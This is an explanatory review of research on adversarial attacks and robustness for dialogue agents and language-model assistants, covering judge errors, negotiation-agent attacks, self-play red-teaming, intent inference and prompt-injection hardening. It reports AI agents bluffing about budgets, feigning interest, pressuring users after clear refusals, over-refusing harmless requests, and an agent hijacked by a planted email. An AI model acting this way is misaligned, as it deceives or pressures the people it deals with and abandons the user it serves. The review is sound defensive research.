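People can't read a thousand replies to every request, so researchers usually leave the scoring to a judge model. Scholten and colleagues' limit assumes the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose a system fails in one reply out of 1,000, and the judge catches 90% of failures but also flags 1% of harmless replies. Out of 100,000 replies, the judge flags 90 real failures and 999 harmless ones, so the system appears to fail almost eleven times as often as it does.

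*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked four judge models against human labels of replies from four open language models under five kinds of attack. People scored 6,642 replies from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a score of 3 or more counted as harmful. On a sample balanced between harmful and harmless replies, the judges did only slightly better than chance. Changing the score at which a reply counted as harmful did not help.

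The judges would probably do better on ordinary replies. People labelled only replies that another judge had already flagged, which left out most of the plain refusals that are easy to score. But researchers count flagged replies as successful attacks, so mistakes on these replies matter most. People rated 5,205 of the 6,642 as harmless, which means that almost four out of five flags were false. (The paper prints the percentages the other way round, but it also reports that low scores were the most common.)

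False flags add up when an attack makes many attempts. One method in the audit tries up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of a request and counts as successful if a single reply is flagged. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, this method is almost certain to be counted as successful even against a system that never gives a harmful reply. In one comparison it appeared to be the strongest attack, but it came last once the researchers corrected for false flags. They recommend this correction and collecting several flagged replies to each request instead of stopping at the first.

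Adding more judges does not solve the problem, because they tend to make the same mistakes. On some requests, the four judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. Keeping only the 41 requests that they scored most accurately raised their average accuracy to 70%, but this selection may leave out harms that are hard to recognise, such as subtle propaganda.

Human labels also depend on how "harmful" is defined. In this audit, people scored whether the model tried to comply, so instructions that would never work could still count as harmful. Rando and colleagues note that non-experts have trouble telling whether dangerous instructions would work. They also describe a bias in tests of defences. If a defence filters replies with a model similar to the judge, both may miss the same harmful replies, and the defence gets a nearly perfect score.

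### Smaller problems with clear answers

Rando and colleagues argue that adversarial problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate for language models than for classifiers. They are harder to define because "harmful" has no formal meaning and the attacker may write anything. If any harmful output counts as a failure, a model fails when it repeats a harmful sentence on request, although this reveals little. The problems are harder to solve because there is no clear loss to maximise and attackers can't change text by small amounts. People therefore often find better attacks than programs do, which makes it difficult to generate strong attacks for adversarial training. Evaluation is harder because judges make mistakes, a model's usefulness has no single measure, and companies may change their models without notice.

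A dialogue system is arguably easier to defend than a classifier, because it only has to avoid certain replies, whatever the user writes, while a classifier has to keep recognising cats under attack. Rando and colleagues respond that a user can split a harmful request into several harmless-looking questions, so the system may give away the information without producing a forbidden reply. They accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but see little improvement in the worst case.

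Schwinn and colleagues independently reached similar conclusions and propose studying smaller problems that don't need a judge. One is getting a model to use slurs, which are much easier to detect than harm in general. Another is extracting a secret key from a model trained to reveal it only when the user enters a particular phrase. Researchers then know that a successful input exists, so an attack that can't find one is too weak. He and Glass had similarly tested their search on replies they knew the system could give.

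Testing each kind of harm separately would also help. Some benchmarks combine toxic replies and copied text in one score, but some developers never trained their models to avoid copying. A low score may therefore reflect what the developers intended rather than how well the model withstands attacks.

Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that progress on small problems may not carry over to real systems. People found that simple rewordings of harmful requests got past the safeguards of most leading models at the time, although automatic attacks had not revealed this weakness. Niu and Bansal's F1 scores need no judge and are easy to reproduce, but they penalise a correct answer that solves the user's problem differently from the one reply in the data.

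Rando and colleagues think the right approach depends on the purpose. A loosely defined attack can be enough to show that a system in use is unsafe if the harm is obvious. But to compare defences, researchers need a problem with a precise definition of success.

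## Attacks on dialogue agents that pursue a goal

Negotiation has a precise definition of success, which open conversation lacks. If two people haggle over a used bicycle, the price shows how well each of them did, however they worded their messages. An attack on a negotiating agent succeeds if the agent gets a worse deal, so no judge model has to score its replies. As in Go, the attacker can do anything the rules allow.

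### Dividing books, hats and balls

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) introduced a game in which two players divide five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player has private values for the items, and the whole set is worth 10 to each player. The players chat in English until one ends the conversation, then each separately states who gets what. Each player scores the value of the items they receive if the statements match, but both score 0 if the statements conflict.

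Lewis and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. One part of the network writes messages, and another reads the finished conversation and chooses how to divide the items. They then trained a copy of the network further by reinforcement learning. It practised against another copy that did not learn, because when both learned at once, their messages drifted away from human language.

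The reinforcement learning (RL) agent outscored its frozen practice partner by 7.1 points to 4.2. Against people it scored only 4.3, less than the imitation agent's 4.7, and the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 77% to 67%. The RL agent had learned to repeat the same demand in new words, which worked on the practice partner, but people often preferred to walk away with nothing. Even without an attacker, tactics an agent learns against one opponent can fail against another.

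### An attacker that answers back

Cheng, Wei and Hsieh (2019) attacked both of these agents in *Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Dialogue Systems*. They define an agent's robustness as its worst result against any opponent the game allows. A reading-comprehension model gets one text and gives one answer, and one misleading sentence can be enough to attack it. But in a negotiation, the attacker's best next message depends on the victim's last reply, and the items and their values change from game to game.

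Cheng and colleagues tested whether a fixed sentence would work as an attack. They collected closing messages from games in which an attacker had done well, let an ordinary agent talk for three turns, and then inserted one of these messages. On average, this attacker finished 1.19 points behind the RL agent.

They therefore trained a black-box adversarial agent. It plays whole games against the frozen victim and learns by reinforcement learning from the reward

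attacker's score − victim's score

The original game isn't zero-sum, because the players value the items differently and can both do well. With this reward, a division worth 8 points to each side gives the attacker a reward of 0, while one worth 6 to the attacker and 2 to the victim gives it 4. The attacker is therefore rewarded for lowering the victim's score as well as for raising its own. It finished 2.32 points ahead of the RL agent and 4.25 ahead of the imitation agent.

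In one game, the items were a book, four hats and a ball. The ball was worth 4 points to the victim, the book 2 and each hat 1. The attacker asked for the hats and two balls, although there was only one ball, and the victim replied that it needed the balls and the hat. The attacker then wrote "take book you get rest", and the victim agreed. This most naturally means that the victim gets the hats and the ball, worth 8 points to it. But when the victim stated the division, it claimed only the book. The victim scored 2 points and the attacker scored 9.

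In the ordinary game, the attacker would have won these points only by foreseeing the victim's odd choice and stating the same division. Cheng and colleagues instead gave the attacker whatever the victim did not claim, so every attacked game ended in a deal. This makes the results hard to compare with ordinary play. The RL agent's average score fell only slightly, from 5.00 against a copy of itself to 4.79 under attack. But only 76% of the ordinary games ended in a deal, and the agent averaged about 6.5 points in those.

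### Choosing the words and the moment

Cheng and colleagues also designed two white-box attacks. In the "reactive" attack, a message has to make the victim end the conversation at once and then choose a bad division. The attacker minimises

(victim's rating of the division it would have chosen) − (its highest rating of any division that favours the attacker)

Suppose the victim's network rates its intended division at 3.0 and the best division for the attacker at 2.2, a difference of 0.8. If changing a word raises the second rating to 3.1, the difference falls to −0.1, and the network now rates the division that favours the attacker higher.

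The search starts from an ordinary message. It blanks out each word in turn to find the one whose removal lowers the difference most, then tries every word in the vocabulary in its place. It keeps the best replacement that still makes the victim end the conversation. Cheng and colleagues allowed only two replacements to keep the message readable. In one game, the message "i need the balls and fine book" led the victim to end the conversation and claim nothing, which left the attacker with all 10 points.

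A second, "preemptive" attack tries to make the victim lower its demands in its next reply, after which the attacker ends the conversation. This is harder because the attacker has to influence a message the victim hasn't written yet. It put the attacker only 0.77 points ahead of the RL agent, compared with 4.95 for the reactive attack.

The attacker also has to choose when to attack. When Cheng and colleagues fixed the turn in advance, the reactive attack's lead varied between 4.84 and 5.52 points, with no clear trend from early to late turns. Their strongest attack, which tries both methods at every turn and sends an ordinary message if neither works, raised the lead to 5.78 points. Timing mattered less here than in Atari games, perhaps because an attacker who can end the negotiation at almost any turn has little reason to wait.

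### Hardening the negotiator

For adversarial training, Cheng and colleagues updated the RL agent and the black-box attacker in turn, to solve

min over victim of max over attacker of (attacker's score − victim's score)

They then ran each attack against the hardened agent in 2,000 random games. Each cell gives the opponent's average score, the agent's average score, and the opponent's lead.

| Opponent | Original RL agent | Hardened agent |
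|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL agent, no forced deal | 5.05 / 5.00 (0.05) | 6.51 / 6.64 (−0.13) |
| Fixed closing message | 5.65 / 6.84 (−1.19) | 4.93 / 7.59 (−2.66) |
| Black-box attacker | 7.11 / 4.79 (2.32) | 5.71 / 7.51 (−1.80) |
| Preemptive attack | 6.78 / 6.01 (0.77) | 5.64 / 7.41 (−1.77) |
| Reactive attack | 8.72 / 3.77 (4.95) | 8.83 / 4.31 (4.52) |
| Both attacks, with waiting | 8.73 / 2.95 (5.78) | 8.05 / 4.07 (3.98) |

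Hardening the agent turned the black-box attacker's lead of 2.32 points into a deficit of 1.80, a change of 4.1 points. Against the five attacks in the full study that the agent had not trained on, the average improvement was only about 1.6 points. The lead of the previously strongest attack fell from 5.78 to 3.98 points. The reactive attack's lead fell by less than half a point, to 4.52, and is now the larger of the two. The worst-case lead therefore fell from 5.78 to 4.52 points.

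The paper's abstract reports that the original RL agent's advantage drops from 2.68 to −5.76. This makes the drop look larger because 2.68 is the agent's lead over the weaker imitation agent, whereas its advantage against a copy of itself would be zero.

The agent did better in ordinary play after hardening. The share of its games with the ordinary RL agent that ended in a deal rose from 76% to 92%, and both sides scored more. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the hardened agent is better at interpreting conversations, which would explain both these gains and its resistance to strange messages. Extra training alone might have produced some of these effects. They did not check this by giving another agent the same amount of additional training against an ordinary partner. They also did not test the hardened agent with people, who had reacted very differently from the frozen partner in Lewis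 and colleagues' experiment.

### A bank's support agent and its customers

In *RL-ADA*, Narayanan, Rajgarhia and Mukherji (2026) trained a support agent for a bank to cope with difficult customers, alternating between training the agent and training an adversarial customer. The agent is a small language model that has to work out what a customer wants, check the customer's identity, and use one of six tools, such as filing a dispute or transferring the call to a person. Each test call has one correct tool, so the main failure, choosing the wrong one, is easy to measure. A judge model also scores the quality of the conversation.

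The customer, a larger language model, gets a reward when the agent uses the wrong tool. It also gets rewards for sounding like a real customer and loses reward for naming its request outright. Without the reward for realism, it might get the agent to use the wrong tool by writing nonsense.

After each match of 180 calls, one side trained further while the other stayed frozen. About 70% of its training material came from calls it had lost, and the rest came from calls it had won, to preserve what already worked. The agent won 59% of calls in the first match and 68% after its first retraining. Its win rate fell to 56% when the customer retrained, rose to 64% when the agent did, and ended at 62% after the customer's last retraining.

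This looks like the rounds of attack and defence in Go, but the standard deviation was 8 percentage points, about as large as most of the changes. Training stopped partly because the win rate had become stable, which could mean that both sides had improved equally or that neither had improved much. Playing the original agent against the final customer would distinguish these possibilities, but Narayanan and colleagues do not report such a match.

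The final agent used the correct tool in all 12 fixed test calls, up from nine for the original agent, and met every requirement in six, up from three. Some of the benefit extended to plain requests. When a customer reported an unfamiliar charge of $89, the original agent transferred the call to a person, while the final agent filed a dispute. But four of the 12 calls still failed outright, now because of mistakes in procedure or conversation. Each gain is only three calls, and the tests involved no real customers.

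Narayanan and colleagues also report that the customer invented a tactic they call "contextual camouflage", hiding its request among realistic details such as shop names and amounts. Their evidence is that direct opening messages rose from 25 to 34 and then 37 out of about 50, while vague ones became rarer. But the customer did not train between the first two matches, so training can't explain the rise from 25 to 34. And their example of the tactic is a vague message about a possible mix-up over two drinks, with no shop name or amount. The customer may have learned to mislead the agent, but these figures don't show how.

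### Users who resist for a reason

*Stop Training Against Soft Users* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes MASP, a method that trains persuasive agents against simulated users. The user model gets a reward for preventing the agent's progress and for reacting rationally. Without the second reward, the user could simply refuse everything, and the agent would learn little, just as a robot learns little from an attack that makes its task impossible. A second model judges whether each of the user's replies makes sense given what the user believes and wants. For example, a user who distrusts a charity should resist at first but may give way after a convincing answer.

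In the main test, the MASP agent had eight exchanges to persuade a user to donate to charity. Against the user trained to resist, it succeeded in 79% of 99 conversations, compared with 58% for an agent trained only to imitate people. Against an easier user, the rates were 86% and 62%. The MASP agent also had scripted help with opening the conversation and asking for the donation. Without these scripts, its success rate against the resisting user was 63%, so adversarial training alone added about five percentage points. With the scripts but no adversarial training, the rate was 62%, so most of the gain came from combining the two.

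Training a simulated user to resist a dialogue agent doesn't always make it a harder opponent. When the agent had to buy goods at a low price, a seller trained as an adversary was easier to bargain with than one trained only to imitate people. Liu, Zhang and colleagues therefore treated the imitation seller as the "hard" opponent in that test.

The failures in the charity test also suggest a risk for ordinary users. Ten of the 21 unsuccessful conversations involved repeated pressure, and in some the agent kept asking after the user had clearly said money was short. An agent that learns to overcome resistance has to recognise when a refusal is final, but stopping doesn't raise its success rate.

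Peng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO*, used a simpler method to make the simulated user harder to please. They froze the user model and gradually made it quicker to end a dull conversation. Unlike the other recent studies here, theirs included a test with people, in which five raters each held 20 conversations with every model. The final agent had been rewarded for keeping the conversation going, and its conversations with the raters lasted 4.95 exchanges on average, up from 4.53 before reinforcement learning. However, the raters found it no more engaging (2.77 out of 4, compared with 2.79).

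### Haggling with hostile sellers

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a language model to buy products from a seller played by a frozen copy of the same model. The buyer has a private budget B, and the seller has a private cost C below which it can't sell. If they agree on a price P, the buyer's reward is

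(B − P) / |B − C|

The reward is 1 if the buyer pays only the seller's cost and 0 if it spends its whole budget or walks away. An offer above the budget ends the negotiation with a reward of −1. The reward can be computed from the prices, so training needs no judge model.

One test product was a cologne, with a budget of $56 and a cost of $23.24. Before training, the buyer offered $50, raised its offer to $56 when the seller refused, and received no reward. After training, it offered $10, $25, and then $30, and got the cologne for $30, a reward of 26/32.76, or about 0.79.

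To close the deal, the trained buyer wrote that it could pay no more than $30, although its budget was $56. Lewis and colleagues' agents had similarly learned to feign interest in worthless items so that they could concede them later. A score makes failure easy to measure, but an agent can raise its score in ways its designer might not want, and here nothing in the reward discouraged bluffing.

The buyer learned this style in stages. It first learned to save money with low opening offers, then made them so low that most sellers refused. After about 20 training steps it began to concede more, and after 30 it lowered its opening offers again while still reaching a deal about 90% of the time.

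Liu, Chen and colleagues then tested the buyer on 128 new products with five kinds of seller. One was OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a stronger model that the buyer had not faced in training. Three were the training seller with an added instruction to beg, insult the buyer, or refuse almost everything. The table gives the average reward and the share of negotiations that ended in a deal.

| Seller | Buyer before training | Buyer after training | GPT-5.4 as buyer |
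|---|---|---|---|
| Training seller | 0.01 / 73% | 0.77 / 92% | 0.40 / 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.27 / 61% | 0.41 / 75% | 0.18 / 91% |
| Begging | −0.02 / 59% | 0.70 / 77% | 0.38 / 89% |
| Insulting | −0.16 / 35% | 0.50 / 73% | 0.23 / 64% |
| Unyielding | −0.37 / 1% | 0.12 / 40% | 0.03 / 7% |

The trained buyer earned the highest reward from every seller. (The GPT-5.4 buyer's figures in the last two rows come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives lower ones, 0.13 and about 0.) But the trained buyer earned only about half as much reward from the GPT-5.4 seller as from the seller it had trained with, and a quarter of its negotiations with the GPT-5.4 seller ended without a deal. Lewis and colleagues' RL agent also lost deals when its partners were tougher than the one it had trained with. Human sellers might walk away even more often, but Liu, Chen and colleagues did not test any.

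The hostile sellers are also weaker opponents than they sound, because their instructions change their manner, but no one trained them to exploit this buyer or searched for messages that would make it overpay. The buyer's low reward against the unyielding seller isn't evidence of a weakness, because even an ideal buyer would get little from a seller who refuses almost every offer.

### New opponents and opponents that adapt

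Other studies also find that training against one opponent helps against different ones. In *Loyal Agents* (2026), language models practised against a single opponent model and learned to protect the interests of the person they represent. Their gains carried over to Claude Haiku 4.5, which they had not faced in training. Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested their charity agent against three simulated users, and its success rate never fell below 74%, while the imitation agent's fell to 55%. The MASP agent did worst against a user other than the one trained to resist it, so the training opponent was not the hardest available.

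In all these tests, neither the agent nor its opponent had faced the other before. An attacker with time to prepare would practise against the finished agent, as the adversaries in Go did when they defeated each hardened version of KataGo. The closest test in dialogue is Cheng and colleagues' white-box search, which computes its messages from the hardened agent's weights and still wins by about four points. In the bank experiment, the customer's first retraining cut the agent's win rate by 12 percentage points, although that could partly be noise.

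Hardening a dialogue agent against one opponent therefore seems to give it partial protection against other opponents that weren't tailored to it, and much less against one that was. The evidence for the weaker protection comes mainly from an attacker that can read the victim's weights, which most users can't do. Cheng and colleagues do not report training a new black-box attacker against their finished agent. Their original attacker needed only four passes through the training games, so this test would take little training, and it would show whether an attacker without access to the weights could also break the defence.

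## Conversations in which the user's intent is hidden

In a negotiation, each side knows that the other wants a better deal, but an open-ended assistant built on a language model often can't tell whether it has an opponent. A user who asks how to open a door lock without the key could be a burglar, but has more likely lost the key. Since both would send the same message, an assistant that judges by that message alone can't refuse burglars without also refusing people who have lost their keys. *Robust Critics* (Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham, 2026) therefore treats intent as something a system has to infer from the whole conversation.

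### How evidence of intent adds up

Suppose 1% of the users who ask about locks mean harm, and these users are three times as likely as the others to ask whether the method leaves marks. When a user asks this, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of bad intent by 3, from 1:99 to 3:99, which is a probability of 3%. Further clues of the same strength raise it quickly:

| Clues so far | Odds of bad intent | Probability |
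|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1:99 | 1% |
| 1 | 3:99 | 3% |
| 2 | 9:99 | 8% |
| 3 | 27:99 | 21% |
| 4 | 81:99 | 45% |
| 5 | 243:99 | 71% |

With one clue per turn, the probability that the user's intent is harmful is 3% after one turn and 45% after four. This assumes that, for a given intent, one clue doesn't make another more likely. Even harmless users tend to ask several questions on the same topic, so the probability after four clues is usually lower in real conversations.

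Waiting for more evidence before refusing means turning away fewer harmless users but stopping fewer harmful ones. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 users mean harm, and each clue appears in 60% of their conversations and 20% of the others. Refusing after one clue stops 60 of the harmful users and turns away 1,980 harmless ones. Refusing only after four clues stops 13 harmful users and turns away 16 harmless ones.

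The best moment to refuse also depends on the stakes. If helping a malicious user is L times as bad as refusing a harmless one, refusing is better once the odds of bad intent exceed 1 to L. After one clue, refusing is better only if L is above 33, but after four clues an L just over 1.2 is enough. An assistant can therefore reasonably discuss locks with a user but should refuse to help the same user with a weapon.

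An attacker who knows the clues can avoid them and write only what a harmless user would write. The probability that the user is malicious then stays at 1%, however long the conversation lasts. The assistant can ask what the user wants the information for. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Sonnet 5 does this earlier in conversations than Sonnet 4.6 did. But the answer is evidence of intent only if malicious users answer differently from harmless ones, and malicious users can lie.

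### One model in both roles

Developers can prepare an assistant for disguised requests by training it against an attacker that learns to disguise them. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, Self-RedTeam, in which a single language model plays both attacker and defender.

Each round starts with a request from a collection that is half harmful and half harmless. As the attacker, the model tries to rewrite a harmful request so that it looks innocent but stays harmful, or a harmless one so that it looks suspicious but stays harmless. As the defender, the same model sees only the rewritten message and replies to it. In both roles it first writes down its reasoning, which the other role never sees. A judge model decides whether the message was harmful, whether the reply was harmful,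 and whether the reply was a refusal. Reinforcement learning then updates the shared weights using the rewards from both roles. The attacker rewrites only half of the requests, so the defender also practises on plain ones.

The defender's reward has one part for avoiding harmful replies and one for refusing only when it should. If each part counts for 1 point, the main outcomes are:

| Message | Reply | Defender's reward |
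|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | 2 |
| Harmful | Safe reply that isn't a refusal | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful reply | −2 |
| Harmless | Helpful reply | 2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 |

The attacker gets the opposite of each of the defender's rewards, so it can win by getting the defender to refuse a harmless request (over-refusal). When half the messages are harmful, a defender that refuses everything earns an average of 1, while one that always responds correctly earns 2. The attacker also gets a small reward for keeping harmful requests harmful and harmless ones harmless. Otherwise it could make every request harmful, and the defender would have no reason to answer anything.

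The second row of the table shows that this reward favours flat refusals over safe alternatives. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) instead trains the defender to answer a harmful request with safe information on a related subject. It also uses separate models for the attacker and defender, whose rewards need not be opposites.

### What the equilibrium guarantees

Liu, Jiang and colleagues prove a safety guarantee for a simplified game between an attacker and a defender. The judge scores the defender's reply −1 if it is unsafe, 0 if it is a refusal, and 0 or more if it is safe. The attacker tries to lower this score and the defender tries to raise it. At a Nash equilibrium, the defender's reply to every possible message is safe.

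The proof is by contradiction. If some message led to an unsafe reply, the attacker could send it every time and hold the defender to −1. The attacker's equilibrium strategy must do at least as well, so the defender would also get −1 at equilibrium. But the defender could get at least 0 by refusing everything, so it would gain by changing its strategy, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium.

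"Safe" here means only that the judge model scores the reply at least 0. A harmful reply therefore counts as safe if the judge fails to recognise the harm, as judges often do in hard cases. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will reach an equilibrium, or that the defender will be useful if it does, since a defender that refuses everything also gives only safe replies.

The proof assumes the defender gives one fixed reply to each message, but language models usually sample their replies. With sampling, the same argument guarantees only that the average score for each message is at least 0. Suppose the defender answers some question well half the time, scoring 1, and harmfully the other half, scoring -1, for an average of 0. If the attacker can already limit the defender's score to 0 with a different message, it gains nothing by asking this question, so the game can be at an equilibrium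 even though half of the replies to the question are harmful.

### Safer replies and needless refusals

Self-RedTeam made models safer, but far from perfectly safe. Liu, Jiang and colleagues applied it to four models that already had ordinary safety training and to a version of Llama without its safeguards. They tested the models on disguised requests from WildJailbreak and on plainly worded, harmless requests from XSTest that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a program. Each cell gives the share before and after training.

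| Model | Harmful replies to disguised harmful requests | Disguised harmless requests answered | XSTest harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.6% → 53.9% | 99.2% → 96.6% | 87.2% → 89.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4% → 48.9% | 99.2% → 97.9% | 94.8% → 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.2% → 37.2% | 99.2% → 96.9% | 95.6% → 96.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5% → 21.4% | 98.4% → 93.6% | 92.4% → 94.9% |
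| Llama-3.1-8B without safeguards | 99.1% → 24.0% | 99.2% → 80.6% | 98.8% → 92.0% |

All five models refused more of the disguised harmless requests after training. The standard Llama's refusal rate rose from 1.6% to 6.4%. Most users are harmless, and if 1% of 10,000 such requests were harmful, the training would prevent about 46 harmful replies and cause about 475 extra refusals of harmless requests. Ordinary requests seldom look this suspicious, though, and the four standard models answered slightly more of the XSTest requests after training than before.

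Some robust training makes models refuse far more requests. Liu, Jiang and colleagues compared their method with latent adversarial training, which perturbs a model's internal activations much as Miyato and colleagues perturbed word embeddings. Latent adversarial training almost eliminated harmful replies, but the share of XSTest requests that Llama answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4%.

Researchers disagree about whether a learning attacker helps prevent over-refusal. *MAGIC* (2026), which describes a similar game, reports that defenders became too cautious when they trained on fixed data or against a fixed attacker. Liu, Jiang and colleagues found a slight effect in the opposite direction. They trained one Qwen2.5-14B model on fixed attacks and another by self-play, and gave both the same extra training on ordinary helpful replies. The model trained on fixed attacks answered 98.8% of the disguised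 harmless requests, and the self-play model answered 96.9%. The self-play model was safer, giving harmful replies to 37.2% of disguised harmful requests, compared with 50.5% for the model trained on fixed attacks. Both studies included harmless requests in the fixed training data, so including them doesn't by itself determine how cautious a model becomes.

Private reasoning before each reply also seems to limit over-refusal, at least in Llama. Without it, Llama answered 52.8% of the disguised harmless requests, compared with 93.6% under the full method. But the full method also includes the training on helpful replies, which may explain part of the gain. Qwen2.5-14B answered 94.8% with neither the reasoning nor this training, 95.5% with reasoning alone and 96.9% with both.

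Self-play also kept the attacks varied. No tactic made up more than 30% of attacks in self-play, whereas an attacker trained against a fixed defender used one tactic in 86.3% of its attacks. The attacks in KataGo's nine rounds of training had lacked this variety.

Training gave weaker protection against attacks spread over several messages. On Qwen2.5-14B, it halved the success rate of a single-message attack, from 21.8% to 10.8%, but the success rate of an attack planned over many turns fell only from 76% to 66%. On Qwen2.5-7B, the success rate of the longer attack fell from 88% to 80%. Each training round consists of one message and one reply, so the defender is never trained to judge intent from a conversation.

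### Guessing the intent at every turn

Belaire and colleagues designed Dialogue Critic Guided Sampling (DCGS) for longer conversations. They model a conversation as an MDP in which the state s is everything written so far, the action is the assistant's reply, and the user's answer leads to the next state s′. The user's intent is hidden, so the assistant has only partial information, as in a POMDP.

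DCGS leaves the language model unchanged and trains "critics", small networks that estimate future reward, to choose among the model's outputs. At each turn, the model writes five guesses about what the user wants. A critic gives each guess z a score Q(s, z), and a softmax turns the five scores into probabilities for choosing one. The model then writes five replies that fit the chosen guess, and a second critic helps choose one in the same way. During training, the guesses always include one that the user is harmless and one that the user is malicious, so the critic learns about both.

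A reply earns 1 point for being safe, and another if the user is harmless and the reply meets the request. A guard model checks safety, and a judge model checks helpfulness. The simulated users in training have known intentions, so the trainer can compute this reward, but the critic has to manage without that knowledge. It learns by moving its estimate toward

r(s, z) + γ · E[Q(s′, z′)]

where r is the reward for the current turn and γ is 0.99.

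If helping a malicious user always produces an unsafe reply, the reward favors refusing once the probability of bad intent, q, exceeds one half. Helping earns 2(1 − q) points on average for that turn, while refusing earns 1. In the lock example, helping is worth 1.10 points after four clues and 0.58 after five, so the assistant should start to refuse at the fifth clue. This threshold treats a harmful reply and a needless refusal as equally bad, which would be a poor rule for requests about dangerous weapons.

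Adding up rewards over several turns can also favor stalling. The conversation ends when the assistant fulfills a harmless request, so helping at once earns 2 points in total, while three safe but unhelpful replies earn 1 + 0.99 + 0.98 = 2.97. A critic that learned these returns exactly would score stalling higher. The test results show little sign of stalling, perhaps because the critic can only choose among replies that an ordinarily helpful model has written.

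The second critic judges how much each word contributes to a reply. It learns from a comparison of the full reply with versions that leave out the word, alone or together with one other:

contribution of a word = average of [I(full reply) − I(reply without the word)]

Here I is the reward plus a measure of how closely the reply matches the guess in meaning. Leaving out pairs of words matters because the effect of one word can depend on another. For example, removing one "not" from "Do not pay accounts that are not verified" makes the instruction dangerous, but removing both makes it harmless again. The critic also uses the words that follow, and the reply's score is the average over its words.

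### The sign of the regret term

A guess that pays off with harmless users may do badly with an attacker. Belaire and colleagues therefore add a "regret" critic δ, which they intend to favour guesses that still work when the user is malicious:

δ(s, z) = r(s, z) − r_min(s) + γ · E[δ(s′, z′)]

r_min(s) is the lowest reward among the current guesses, so δ measures how much better a guess does than the worst one, now and in later turns. The robust version of DCGS then replaces Q in the softmax with

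β · Q(s, z) − (1 − β) · δ(s, z)

with β = 0.2. But a high δ is good, and this formula subtracts it.

In the lock example, after five clues and with one turn left, acting on the guess "harmless" is worth 0.58 and acting on "malicious" is worth 1. Their δ values are 0 and 0.42, respectively. The combined scores are 0.2 × 0.58 − 0 = 0.12 for "harmless" and 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.42 = −0.14 for "malicious", so the softmax picks "harmless", the worse guess, 56% of the time. If the formula added δ instead of subtracting it, the softmax would pick "malicious" 60% of the time.

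With one turn left, the combined score equals (2β − 1) · r plus a constant, so any β below one half reverses the order of the guesses. Over a longer conversation, if M is the total that the worst guess at each turn would earn, then δ = Q − M and the score becomes −0.6Q + 0.8M. The M term raises the score of conversations in which even a wrong guess does little damage, as intended, but the Q term still penalises high reward. Subtracting regret would make sense if it measured how far a guess falls short of the best one.

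Belaire and colleagues also prove that the softmax choice scores at least as high on average as a random pick from the model's own guesses. This holds for any score, including one with the wrong sign, so the proof doesn't show that the printed formula's sign is right. The version with regret did defend better in their main tests, which suggests that their program differs from the printed formula or that the gain has another cause.

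### Results in simulated conversations

In the tests, a language model played users who worked toward a harmful or harmless request over several turns. Each cell gives the share of malicious users the assistant did not help, followed by the share of harmless users it helped. CARES-18k contains medical questions, and RedBench includes many harmless requests that sound dangerous.

| System | CARES-18k | WildJailbreak | RedBench |
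|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.0% / 90.0% | 45.0% / 99.0% | 8.8% / 100% |
| Zephyr-7B, adversarially trained (CAT) | 65.0% / 80.0% | 30.0% / 65.0% | 34.4% / 75.8% |
| Zephyr-7B with DCGS, no regret | 56.1% / 97.5% | 60.5% / 99.0% | 56.6% / 97.5% |
| Zephyr-7B with DCGS and regret | 62.5% / 95.0% | 69.0% / 90.0% | 64.6% / 95.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 45.9% / 99.0% | 48.3% / 98.0% | – |
| GPT-5.4-mini with DCGS and regret | 75.5% / 96.2% | 71.3% / 98.5% | – |

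CAT, which trains a model against continuous perturbations instead of real text, defended slightly better than DCGS on medical questions but much worse on the other two collections, and it helped fewer harmless users on all three. The regret critic improved the defence on every collection, but on WildJailbreak it reduced the share of harmless users who got help, from 99% to 90%.

The critics also worked with GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger model whose weights Belaire and colleagues could not access. Giving that model more time to reason raised its defence rate by only about 4 points on medical questions and 2.5 on WildJailbreak, so the gain from DCGS probably comes from more than extra reasoning. About a quarter of the attacks still succeeded. The simulated attackers had not trained against the critics, and many published defences fail against attackers who adapt to them.

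### Assistants in public use

Developers who train their assistants against learned attackers mostly write about prompt injection, in which a web page, email or file contains instructions meant to take over an assistant working for an honest user. Defending against it is in one respect easier than judging a user's intent, because the system can know which text came from the user and which from a web page, and can learn to ignore instructions in the latter without guessing what anyone wants. A program can often check whether an attack worked, for example by looking for a message the user never asked for.

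OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker trained by reinforcement learning against the agent in the company's web browser. The attacker could try an attack in a simulation, read the agent's private reasoning and revise the attack before submitting it. In one demonstration, the agent read a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead of writing an out-of-office reply. OpenAI trained the agent on such attacks and released the new version to all users of the browser. It gave no figures for the improvement and said that prompt injection is unlikely to ever be fully solved.

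In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker at OpenAI with about as much computation as the company uses for the reinforcement learning of its main models. In each round, the program picks a task, a defender and a place where outsiders could plausibly insert text. The attacker tests drafts on the defender and submits a final version, which gets no reward if it breaks the rules. The defender then continues its task with the attack in place. The attacker gets a reward if the attack succeeds, and the defender gets one for resisting it and finishing the task. The attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks when it trained against a single defender, so Wallace and colleagues trained it against many.

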